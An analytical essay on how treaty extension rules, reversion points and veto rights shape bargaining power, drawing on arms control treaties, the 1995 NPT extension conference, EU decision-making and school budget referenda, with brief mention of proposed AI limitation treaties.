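# Reversion points and veto power in treaty extension rules

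## What does a treaty's extension rule decide?

Many treaties run for a limited time. Laurence Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) cites a random sample of 146 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, of which two-thirds had a finite duration, ranging from 44 per cent of human rights agreements to nearly 80 per cent of economic ones. Drafters of such a treaty have to settle what happens when its term ends. Treaties without an end date raise much the same problem, since a party may one day want to leave. A treaty's extension rule is the set of provisions that fix when the parties decide on the treaty's future, which of them decide, and what happens if they decide nothing. The situation that takes effect without a decision is the reversion point.

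A treaty's extension rule decides what happens if the parties haven't agreed on what to do when its term ends. Suppose two states have agreed to hold no more than 1,000 long-range missiles each, and the ten-year term of their treaty ends on 31 December. One government wants to keep the treaty as it is, the other wants changes, and by the last evening they have signed nothing. If the treaty lapses unless both renew it, the limit is gone on 1 January and either state may lawfully build its 1,001st missile. If the treaty continues unless a party ends it, the limit still binds both states. To leave, the dissatisfied government then has to give notice of withdrawal, wait out the period the treaty prescribes and defend its decision in public. If the treaty renews itself for five more years unless a party objects by the end of June, the limit continues unless the dissatisfied government sent an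 objection by that deadline.

### The parts of an extension rule

An extension rule has five parts, and drafters can set each of them separately. One is the decision date, by which the parties must decide whether to extend the treaty, and it often falls well before the treaty expires. In the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces. The treaty had a term of 15 years, and Article XVII required the parties to meet at least a year before expiry to consider an extension. *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* reproduces the review clause of the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, under which the first joint review comes about ten years before the end date.

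The outcome of silence is the legal position the day after the deadline if no party has signed or sent anything. People usually mean this part of the rule when they speak of a treaty's default.

The rule must also specify whose consent is needed to change that outcome. A required consenter is a state whose agreement the parties need to renew, amend or end a treaty. The term always applies to a particular decision. Both parties to START I were required consenters for an extension, for example, but either could withdraw without the other's permission. Treaties with many parties have more options for whose consent to require. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for restrictions on the most advanced AI systems, would require the signatories to agree before the arrangement moves to its next phase. If unanimity looks too unlikely, it offers the alternative of naming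 a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough. The other signatories would still be parties to the treaty, but not required consenters for that move.

Notice is the warning a state must give the other parties before it leaves a treaty or stops a renewal. The most common notice periods are twelve months and six months, according to Helfer. The notice is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs, and most withdrawal clauses require no justification. The main exception is arms control treaties, which require the departing state to explain its reasons, though it generally judges for itself whether events were grave enough to justify leaving.

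The tail is the time between a failure to renew and the date obligations end. A failure at START I's extension meeting would have left a tail of about a year, while a failure at the first review of the trade agreement leaves about ten. Some tails outlast the treaty, as in the investment treaties Helfer cites, which protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after termination.

Notice and tail often overlap, because every party's obligations continue in full during the notice period, but drafters can also use that period for other purposes. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a draft treaty against the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Under the withdrawal clause in Article XV, a departing state gives twelve months' notice. During those months, it must transfer its large clusters of AI chips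 to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Even after it has left, the other parties may take protective action against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

### Three defaults

Under a lapse default, also called a sunset clause, the treaty ends on a set date unless the required states agree to renew it. Under a continuation default, the treaty stays in force unless the required state or states act to end it. Under rollover subject to objection, the treaty has a term but renews for another period unless a party objects by a deadline.

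American and Soviet negotiators used all of these between 1974 and 1991. START I was set to lapse unless both states agreed to extend it. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons and renews automatically every five years. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated the two states' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, had no end date (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles*).

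| Default | Treaty and clause | If the parties do nothing | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | START I, Article XVII: "If the Parties so decide, this Treaty will be extended" | The treaty ends after 15 years | Both parties together, for five years at a time |
| Rollover subject to objection | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Article V: "unless either Party notifies the other of its termination" | The treaty renews itself for five years | Either party, at least six months before the period ends |
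| Continuation | INF Treaty, Article XV: "This Treaty shall be of unlimited duration" | The treaty stays in force | Either party, by withdrawing on six months' notice |

Either state could leave the Threshold Test Ban Treaty or the INF Treaty without the other's consent, but the treaties differ in when a state could leave and what it had to declare. An objection under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty needs no reasons, but it takes effect only at the end of a five-year period. A state could leave the INF Treaty at any time, provided it declared that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and START I contain the same supreme-interests exit, so a state that did not want to wait for the end of a term had another way out. Helfer observes that many two-party agreements combine a limited term with termination on notice in this way because the combination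 keeps the parties' options open.

Of the two treaties with terms, START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, entered into force only in February 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The other, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, entered into force in December 1990 and was still legally in force when *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) appeared, so it had rolled over three times by then. The clause was not the only reason, since both states had stopped testing nuclear weapons by the end of 1992 and neither had much reason to object to a cap on the size of tests.

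*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on AI that would stay in force by default, with twelve months' notice required to withdraw. Its drafting notes cite the unlimited duration of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The notes say exit should be hard because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow.

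### Ending a treaty and leaving one

Termination means that a treaty ceases to exist for all its parties. Withdrawal, which many treaties call denunciation, means that one state ends its own membership. In a treaty between two parties, withdrawal by either one in practice ends the treaty, since a treaty cannot continue with one member. The INF Treaty, for example, ceased to be in force on 2 August 2019, the day the United States formally withdrew. When one state leaves a treaty of twenty, the other nineteen normally keep the same obligations to one another.

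Drafters can depart from that pattern. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women ends for every party if withdrawals bring the number of parties below six. Under the 1922 naval treaty, one power's notice ended the limits for every signatory.

When a treaty lapses, it ends for every party. If a treaty among twenty states expires because one state whose consent was required refused to renew it, the obligations also end for the nineteen that wanted to keep them. Rollover can have the same effect. In the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement, an objection from any one of the ten parties stops the next extension. By contrast, a state that withdraws from a multiparty treaty usually releases only itself, and the remaining parties can decide whether to keep the treaty.

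The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the general rules on treaties between states, fills gaps in a treaty's own text. Under Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may withdraw, as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. The parties can therefore unanimously end a treaty of unlimited duration or waive a notice period. Under the same article, a treaty with no termination clause continues indefinitely, and ending it by agreement requires every party's consent. Article 55 adds that a multilateral treaty does not terminate merely because its membership has fallen below the number it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

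Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. A party may not leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer describes how this wording emerged as a compromise. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice advised the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention, to presume that these treaties last until all parties agree to end them, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Sir Humphrey Waldock disagreed with that presumption in a later report and sorted treaties by type. Under his scheme, states could leave a trade treaty or a military alliance, but boundary, peace and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. His list divided the Commission, and the final text refers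 to a treaty's "nature" without defining it.

On Waldock's view, therefore, no party could withdraw unilaterally from an arms limit with no exit clause, but under the text that states adopted, lawyers could argue for or against a right to withdraw. More than half of the security agreements in a 2010 sample that Helfer cites had no exit clause.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without an exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee applied the tests in Article 56 and concluded that states could not denounce the Covenant, because it was not the temporary kind of treaty that implies a right to do so. The UN Secretary-General relied on Article 54 and took the position that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties consented, which is about as strong as a continuation default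 gets. Denmark, for one, notified him that it did not consent. North Korea submitted an overdue report to the Committee in 2000 and appears to have accepted that it was still a party. The case is a weaker guide to arms treaties, since the Committee's reasoning rested partly on the idea that human rights belong to a country's people and not to its government.

The Vienna Convention also recognises grounds for exit that do not depend on the extension rule, such as another party's material breach and, within narrow limits, a fundamental change of circumstances. A state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect.

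### Two meanings of "status quo"

Writers on treaties often say that a rule protects the status quo, a phrase that can refer to opposite outcomes when a treaty is near its end date. It may mean the existing terms, the obligations in force when the parties decide on extension, or it may mean the world without a treaty, on the reasoning that states start out free and regain that freedom when they fail to agree. In the missile example, a minister who promised on 31 December to defend the status quo might intend to keep the cap of 1,000 or to let it lapse. Under a continuation default, the existing terms are also the reversion point, so the ambiguity does little harm. Under a lapse default, the parties have the existing terms today but will have no treaty if they do nothing, so an argument that switches between the two senses will credit the wrong state with the advantage of inaction.

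Ending a treaty also does not restore the situation that existed before it. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases the parties from further performance when a treaty terminates, but it leaves intact any legal situation they created by carrying the treaty out. Missiles that the two states have scrapped remain destroyed, and inspectors still remember what they saw.

Each state then reacts to the other's new freedom. A state's no-treaty payoff is what it expects to get if the treaty ends, after all parties have adjusted. Suppose both states in the example have 1,000 missiles when the treaty lapses, and one can build 200 a year while the other can build 50. If both build as fast as they can, after three years one will have 1,600 and the other 1,150. The no-treaty payoff includes that later position, the cost of the build-up, the risk of war and the chance that one side holds back. It is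 a forecast, and officials within one government may disagree about it.

In this example, the state that can build 200 missiles a year is the leader, meaning the state ahead in the capability that the treaty limits, and the state behind is the laggard. An equal cap can hide the gap between them because the lead is then in production capacity rather than deployed missiles. A leader may want the treaty to end because it expects to win a build-up, or it may prefer to keep the cap and save the money, so knowing which state leads is not enough to tell which one wants the treaty to continue.

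## Who can block renewal, and who can block an ending?

Once each state has compared the existing terms with its no-treaty payoff, some will want the treaty to continue and others will want it to end. The extension rule determines which side must persuade the other. A veto can only prevent a decision, so the reversion point is the only outcome a state can secure with a veto alone.

Suppose three states have capped their missiles, any collective decision about the treaty needs all three, and none of them can withdraw. State A wants to keep the cap for good, State B would accept either outcome, and State C wants the cap gone. Under a lapse default, the three must decide whether to renew, and C can end the treaty by refusing. This power is a renewal veto. Under a continuation default, with the same preferences and unanimity rule, they must decide whether to end the treaty, and A can keep the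 cap by refusing. A also has a renewal veto under the lapse default, but using it would end the cap A wants to keep.

### What follows when states fail to agree

Theorists of collective choice have generally favored unanimity because a decision that everyone approves should leave nobody worse off. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf objected that the effect of any voting rule, including unanimity, depends on what happens without agreement. He called this the "default condition" or "reversion rule" and credited Elinor Ostrom with pointing out its importance in 1984. When governments first negotiate an arrangement, failure to agree leaves each of them free to act alone, and a government that sees no benefit stays out or has to be compensated for joining. Once the arrangement is running and members cannot leave, failure to agree means that existing policy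 continues. Under unanimity, a single member that still prefers the existing policy can then block its change or abolition, however badly the policy suits new circumstances.

One of Scharpf's cases is the European Community's Common Agricultural Policy. France wanted an open European market for its farmers and West Germany wanted high prices for its own, so the founding compromise guaranteed prices far above the world level. The subsidies this required rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Britain and, to a lesser extent, West Germany paid more into the budget than they received and tried to restrain the spending. They got their opportunity in 1984, when the Community was short of money and an increase in the VAT revenue that members passed on to it also needed unanimous agreement. The price guarantees would continue if governments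 failed to agree, but the Community would not get the extra revenue, so the contributors' veto over it gave them leverage. The members adopted production quotas for milk, although Scharpf considered them fairly permissive.

Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, used the same distinction to test Arild Underdal's well-known "law of the least ambitious program", which he proposed in a 1980 book on North-East Atlantic fisheries. Underdal argued that if an arrangement needs the agreement of all significant parties, they will adopt only measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He later restricted the law to pivotal parties, those the agreement cannot do without.

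Hovi and Sprinz point out that Underdal's law assumes that states return to deciding alone if they fail to agree. This is true both when governments negotiate a new treaty and when a treaty that lapses by default reaches its end date. The party that values the treaty least can therefore block its renewal, just as it could have blocked the original agreement.

The law does not hold when existing policy continues unless governments agree to change it, because the policy's strongest supporter can then block any change. In 1996 and 1997, for example, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to restrict the European Court of Justice, partly by limiting states' liability for breaches of Community law to grave cases. Changing the Court's powers required a treaty amendment approved by every member. Britain could not get unanimous approval, so the least ambitious proposal failed and the Court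 kept its powers. Under the same rule, Britain could also have blocked any increase in those powers.

A minority can keep a measure in force even when decisions don't require unanimity. Parties to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species need a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species and another to lift the ban, so just over a third of the votes can block a new ban or preserve an existing one. Similarly, any permanent member of the Security Council could keep the UN sanctions on Iraq in force by vetoing their removal, which lawyers call a reverse veto.

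A veto guarantees that a state will do no worse than the reversion point, but the order of voting can determine how much better it does. In one of Hovi and Sprinz's models, two states both prefer either of two reforms to existing policy, but one favours the stronger reform and the other the weaker. If they vote on the stronger reform first, its opponent can safely reject it, knowing that the other state will then accept the weaker one over no reform. If they vote on the weaker reform first, the stronger one wins by the same reasoning.

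George Tsebelis defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, and he finds that adding veto players makes policy more stable or leaves its stability unchanged. When his theory is applied to treaties, "status quo" has to mean the reversion point. If a treaty continues by default, giving more states a veto over termination makes the existing terms harder to end. If it lapses by default, each additional state whose consent is required for renewal can end the treaty by refusing. A drafter who equated the status quo with the existing terms might give ten states a veto over renewal to make the treaty secure, and would make it more fragile.

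### How many states it takes

If *k* of a treaty's *n* parties must agree to a decision, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it, because their refusal leaves only *k* − 1 to agree. The table applies this to a treaty with five parties, again assuming that none of them withdraws.

| Default | Rule | Smallest group that can keep the treaty | Smallest group that can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | All five must agree to renew | 5 | 1 |
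| Lapse | Four of five must agree to renew | 4 | 2 |
| Lapse | Three of five must agree to renew | 3 | 3 |
| Continuation | All five must agree to end it | 1 | 5 |
| Continuation | Four of five must agree to end it | 2 | 4 |
| Continuation | Three of five must agree to end it | 3 | 3 |
| Rollover subject to objection | One objection stops renewal | 5 | 1 |
| Rollover subject to objection | Three objections stop renewal | 3 | 3 |

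The default matters most under unanimity, where switching it from expiry to continuation raises the number of states needed to end the treaty from one to five. Requiring four votes instead of five removes every single-state veto but still leaves a large difference between the defaults. Under simple majority, the difference disappears if all five parties vote, but returns if some abstain or stay away, or if the number of parties is even. With six parties, a majority is four, so a three-to-three split leaves the default in effect.

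If a treaty renews automatically unless a party objects, each party has as much power to end it as it would if renewal required every party's signature. The two rules differ when a government misses the deadline or cannot decide, because its inaction helps to continue the treaty under automatic renewal but helps to end it if signatures are required.

All of these rules concern decisions that bind every party, so a refusal that blocks renewal ends the treaty for everyone. If each party instead decides about its own membership, a refusal removes only the refusing state. Italy suggested such a clause in 1967 during the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations. The treaty would have run for a set number of years and then renewed automatically for equal terms "for those governments" that had not given six months' notice of withdrawal.

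Even a powerful state may be unable to block a treaty. Hovi and Sprinz note that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. The other states could legally go ahead without the United States, and enough of them chose to.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension clause

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in March 1970. It divides its parties into five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a weapon before 1967 and promised to negotiate on disarmament, and all others, which promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1995 the parties had to decide how long the treaty would last. They argued over the voting rule and the reversion point, so the case shows how the two work together in a treaty with many members.

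The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the text, wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Thomas Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1989) traces how other governments, including Italy, West Germany and Switzerland, resisted a permanent commitment. The Swiss argued that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms. But with a simple expiry date, governments would have to repeat the original political fight to renew the treaty. Graham also observed that any party that knew when the treaty might end would feel pressure to be ready to obtain nuclear weapons immediately afterwards.

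In January 1968 the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the talks offered a compromise, which became Article X.2. Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether it should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods".

Under the majority rule, no single government, not even a nuclear-weapon state, could veto extension. Each nuclear-weapon state could veto amendments, which need the approval of a majority that includes all of these states and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article X.2 authorised the conference to set the treaty's duration, so the parties could do this without an amendment.

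The rule required a majority of all parties, including those that did not attend. *The NPT Extension Conference*, a workshop paper written before the conference, calculated that an option would need 83 votes if the treaty had 165 parties by 1995. The treaty actually had 178 parties, so an option needed 90 votes, and 89 parties could block it by voting against it, abstaining or not attending.

### The dispute over what would happen without a decision

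Article X.2 did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority. In June 1988 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the UN General Assembly that the treaty "expires in 1995" and proposed negotiating a replacement. India was not a party to the treaty, but Nigeria was, and its delegate also spoke of expiry that October. He warned that some states might have no incentive to extend the treaty unless they received binding assurances against nuclear attack.

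Graham, who was general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency but wrote in a personal capacity, replied that the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. He argued that every option in Article X.2 was a form of continuation. He also cited the negotiations. Egypt had accepted the clause in 1968 on condition that it could not allow the treaty to be terminated after 25 years, and the American representative had described the conference as deciding "how much longer the treaty should continue". The scholar George Fischer had concluded from the same negotiations that a majority could end the treaty after 25 years. Graham answered that a majority could do this only by choosing a final fixed period and letting it run out.

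Graham had the better evidence about what the drafters intended. The wording supports him less, because a treaty that "shall be extended" by a decision would seem to need a decision to extend it. He also worked for a government that favoured a permanent treaty.

A blocking group's power depended on which reading was correct. On the Indian and Nigerian reading, 89 parties could have ended the NPT by withholding their votes from every option. On Graham's reading, the same 89 could only have left it running without a fixed term, which was close to what the United States wanted. But a majority could still have set an end date later, so supporters of a permanent treaty had reason to seek a decision even if Graham was right.

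### One period, many periods or no end date

The clause was also unclear about what "period or periods" allowed. At a preparatory meeting in September 1994, non-aligned states, mostly developing countries outside the Western and Eastern groups, proposed 25-year extensions with or without a further vote. The chair asked South Africa for a legal analysis, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. The resulting *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994), from the Office of the Chief State Law Adviser, distinguished three options.

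Under indefinite extension, the treaty would end only if all its parties consented or withdrew. Under a single fixed period, it would end automatically when the period expired, because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference. The lawyers thought that allowing the parties to simply use the article again would read it too broadly, though they accepted that political will would decide in the end. PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), a retrospective discussion, describes extension for a single fixed period as "a death sentence for the treaty".

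The option of several fixed periods required more interpretation. The lawyers reasoned that if one period followed another forever, the result would be the same as indefinite extension, so the parties must have meant something to happen between periods. They proposed that the parties could decide whether to continue at the review conference near the end of each period. With a "positive" mechanism, the treaty would continue only if a majority voted for the next period. With a "negative" mechanism, it would continue unless a majority voted to stop. The lawyers thought both were permissible and treated the choice between them as a political one.

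Under the positive mechanism, a treaty lapses unless a majority of all parties vote to renew it, while under the negative mechanism it continues unless a majority vote to end it. If all 178 parties vote, the two differ by a single vote, since 89 opponents can end the treaty under the positive mechanism and 90 can under the negative. The difference matters more when some parties don't vote. If 80 parties vote to continue, 58 vote to stop, and 40 are absent or abstain, neither side has the required 90 votes. The treaty then ends under the positive mechanism, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents, and continues under the negative.

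Absences were a real possibility. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka presided over the 1995 conference. In *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), he recalls that developing countries with small missions found it easier to attend in New York than in Geneva, where the parties had held their earlier reviews.

Treaty specialists George Bunn and Charles Van Doren had explored 25-year periods with the negative mechanism, and a South African proposal modified their idea to require a positive vote. Venezuela wanted one 25-year extension followed by a second extension conference, which drew the objection that the treaty did not authorize one. Nigeria preferred a single fixed term.

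Many governments without nuclear weapons hoped that the prospect of losing the treaty would press the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. Dhanapala shared this view and personally favoured automatic 25-year periods that a majority could stop. The threat would have been harder to carry out under that rule than under one requiring a positive vote for renewal, because dissatisfied states would have needed 90 votes to end the treaty and could not simply have withheld their support.

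### How the conference decided

When the conference opened on 17 April 1995, indefinite extension had many supporters but no proven majority. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counted 78 states in favour, excluding China, among the 116 that spoke in the opening debate. Ten offered alternatives, eighteen gave no preference, and three opposed indefinite extension outright. Seven Arab states opposed it unless membership became universal, which for them chiefly meant Israel joining.

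Canada collected signatures for a short draft decision in favour of indefinite extension. By the third week it had at least the 90 it needed, according to the Acronym Institute. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Canada submitted the draft on behalf of 103 states and that eight more joined later. Mexico tabled a rival draft that combined indefinite extension with recommendations on disarmament and other matters. Indonesia and ten other states, later joined by three more, proposed rolling 25-year periods.

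Accounts of the Indonesian draft differ on what would happen at the end of each extension period, the point that mattered most for blocking power. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) describes periods that would follow one another automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. Dhanapala describes a review and extension conference at the end of each period but does not specify what would happen if that conference failed to agree. Malaysia, a sponsor of the draft, told the conference that the draft would have amounted to indefinite extension, which fits the automatic version better.

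The parties also had to settle how to choose among several proposals. They agreed to vote on all the drafts at once, so no group could gain from the order of voting. If no draft won a majority, they would drop the least popular one and vote again. They never agreed whether the ballot should be secret. Non-aligned states wanted secrecy to protect themselves from pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted an open roll call.

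Canada's list of 111 sponsors did not make the result certain. If 22 of them had voted differently and no other state had replaced them, the draft would have had 89 votes, one too few. Dhanapala thought the outcome of a vote was uncertain because Mexico's draft appealed to many of Canada's sponsors, and Malaysia maintained afterwards that a secret ballot would have gone the other way. But with an open ballot and no agreed alternative, the sponsors had little reason to defect. The non-aligned states tried to unite at a meeting in Bandung in late April but failed. Rauf and Johnson judge that the attempt came far too late.

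The voting rule set how many states the supporters needed, but it does not explain how they got them. Christopher Westdal, a Canadian ambassador, acknowledged that powerful countries had applied pressure. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy, attributes the result to the unrivalled power of the United States after the Cold War. Rauf and Johnson also stress pressure, but conclude that most governments had decided for themselves that their security required either indefinite extension or something like the rolling option. The Indonesian draft had few sponsors, but this is consistent with their conclusion, since a state that would accept either version had no need to oppose the one that was winning.

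Although a majority was legally enough, the parties wanted to decide by consensus if they could, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains. This is common practice. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of the decision rules in agreements but 79 per cent of those that members use. Dhanapala feared that an open division would damage the treaty and built a package around South Africa's proposal for a set of principles on disarmament and a stronger review process. States that lacked the votes to stop indefinite extension could still withhold consensus, which gave them some influence over the package.

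On 11 May Dhanapala told the conference that a vote was unnecessary because a majority clearly existed, and asked whether anyone objected to the package. Nobody did, and the parties adopted indefinite extension together with the two decisions on principles and reviews. They then adopted a separate resolution on the Middle East. Several governments recorded their disagreement immediately afterwards. Syria said it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined the treaty and accepted inspections. Malaysia said the decision did not have consensus. Jordan still preferred the Indonesian draft but deferred to the majority.

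All three remained bound by the treaty. If extension had required unanimity and the treaty had expired without an extension, any one of them could have ended the NPT for all 178 parties. They might not have done so, since Malaysia affirmed its commitment to the treaty in the same speech. But the other parties would have needed to satisfy each of them.

The decision to extend the NPT indefinitely also raised the threshold for ending it. At the conference, 90 parties could have set an end date by choosing a single fixed period. Ending the treaty for everyone now requires the consent of every party, and an amendment to add an end date would bind only the states that ratified it. A single party can still withdraw on three months' notice under the treaty's supreme-interests clause.

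## How much can a state extract by withholding consent?

A state with a veto can hold the other parties to the reversion point. How much they will concede to avoid it depends on how much they would lose there and whether they believe the state would refuse. Economists have worked this out for the simpler case, where one side makes a final offer that the other can only accept or reject, and for the case where both sides can make offers.

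### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models these votes. In the model, only one official, the "setter", may propose a budget, and the setter wants to spend as much as possible. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. If a majority votes no, spending goes to a level that the law has already fixed, such as zero or last year's budget.

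In theory, candidates or parties competing to offer budgets would end up proposing the median voter's ideal. A setter with no competitors can do better by proposing the largest budget that at least half the voters prefer to the reversion point. When the reversion budget is below what the median voter wants, lowering it makes rejection worse for voters, which usually raises the budget they approve and never reduces it. When the reversion budget is at or above that level, the setter cannot get any increase.

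Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve little or nothing for a new bridge if the old one is sound, but a great deal if it is falling down. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win a vote for a structure so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one.

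The model also implies that taxpayers can be better off if officials may collect some tax without asking them. With that money guaranteed, officials can no longer threaten to shut the service down.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to a 1976 bill in Congress that would have required federal programmes to obtain new authority at least every five years. Supporters of this "sunset" bill wanted to end outdated programmes. Romer and Rosenthal thought it might instead strengthen agencies whose programmes a majority wanted to keep, since each agency could present a choice between its own budget and no programme. An expiry date in a treaty gives the same opportunity to whoever controls the renewal text.

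### Evidence from school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its reversion points varied for reasons that had little to do with current politics. The amount a district could raise without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. In many districts that amount was zero or too low to keep the schools open.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year, controlling for income, the local tax cost of schooling and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Where the reversion point was just below that threshold, officials proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than where it was just above. The 14.3 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that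 implies a range of about 4 to 25 per cent, but its direction matches the model's prediction. In their model, lowering the reversion point further below the threshold had no additional effect, because neither $50 nor $150 per student would keep the schools open.

The reversion point that mattered was the one voters believed in. Districts also received state aid averaging $229 per student, which they would have kept after a failed vote. Voters acted as if this money did not exist. Had they counted it, nearly all of them would have seen that a failed vote left enough money to open the schools. Officials could therefore exploit a threat that was often weaker than voters believed. Ladha and his co-authors inferred this ignorance from spending patterns and did not survey voters, so other explanations remain possible.

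Oregon later changed its law in a way that more closely resembles a treaty's switch from a lapse default to a continuation default. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's budget in dollars if voters rejected a new one, much as a continuation default keeps the last agreed terms in place after a failed vote. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the reversion point as a threat.

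Only some officials used the threat. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, attributes it to large districts, where low reversion budgets and implicit threats of closure produced more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found a similar difference among 544 New York districts. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed spending close to what the median voter wanted. A proposer can exploit a bad reversion point, but has reason to do so only if it wants something the other side does not.

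### A treaty on a scale from 0 to 100

The model applies to a treaty if strictness replaces spending. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban), and the existing terms are at 40. One state proposes new terms, and the other, the responder, can only accept or reject them. The responder's ideal is 60, and it dislikes a treaty that is ten points too strict as much as one that is ten points too lax. It will accept any proposal that is at least as close to 60 as the reversion point is.

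Under a lapse default, the reversion point is 0, which is 60 points from the responder's ideal. No point on the scale is further from that ideal, so the responder will accept any proposal, and the proposer gets what it wants, whether that is 20 or 100.

Under a continuation default, the reversion point is 40, only 20 points from the responder's ideal, so the responder will accept anything between 40 and 80. A proposer that wants 100 has to settle for 80, and one that wants 20 has to settle for 40 because the responder would reject anything weaker and keep the existing treaty.

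The table adds the results when the state whose ideal is 60 makes the offer instead.

| Proposer's ideal | Responder's ideal | Result under a lapse default | Result under a continuation default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Both states have a veto in every row, but a veto gives a state leverage only if the state would rather use it than accept what the other side wants. Under the lapse default, the responder whose ideal is 60 could end the treaty by refusing to sign. But it likes having no treaty less than a treaty at 20 or at 100, so it accepts whichever one the proposer offers. The responder whose ideal is 20 is in a stronger position because losing the treaty would leave it only 20 points from its ideal. It can therefore turn down a treaty at 60 and hold the proposer to 40.

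In the first two rows, a lapse default also helps both the proposer that wants a complete ban and the one that wants weak limits, because the responder fears losing the treaty. A state that expects to control the renewal text may therefore favour a sunset clause even if it wants the limits to last.

With more parties and a unanimity rule, the proposer has to satisfy the state that is hardest to please. Suppose the proposer wants 100 and a third state, whose ideal is 45, must also consent. Under continuation, this state stays five points from its ideal if there is no new agreement, so it will accept nothing above 50. Under lapse, it will accept anything up to 90. Adding the third state moves the outcome 30 points further from the proposer's ideal under continuation and 10 points further under lapse.

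These results depend on the proposer making a single offer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, 2022) let the proposer make several offers in turn, each against the winner of the previous vote. With enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy whatever the original default was, even if voters foresee the whole sequence. This works when there is always some alternative that both she and a majority prefer to the current option, which is usually true when the decision covers many issues or she can add side payments.

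The result might apply to a treaty that a majority can extend, but it does not apply to one that needs everyone's consent. A state with a veto can reject every proposal in the sequence and keep the reversion point, so extra rounds cannot leave it worse off than the reversion point would. On the strictness scale, a proposer that wants 100 still gets no more than 80 under continuation.

### When both sides can make offers

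Rosenthal (1990) conceded in *The Setter Model* that his model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". This restriction matters for treaties because a government can answer an offer with a counter-offer. In the example above, the state that wants 100 has more to lose from a lapse than the responder does, and it gets everything it wants only because the responder cannot make a counter-offer.

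The standard model of two-sided bargaining is the solution John Nash proposed in 1950. Under it, when two sides can divide the benefits of an agreement in any proportion, each receives what it would have had without the agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds.

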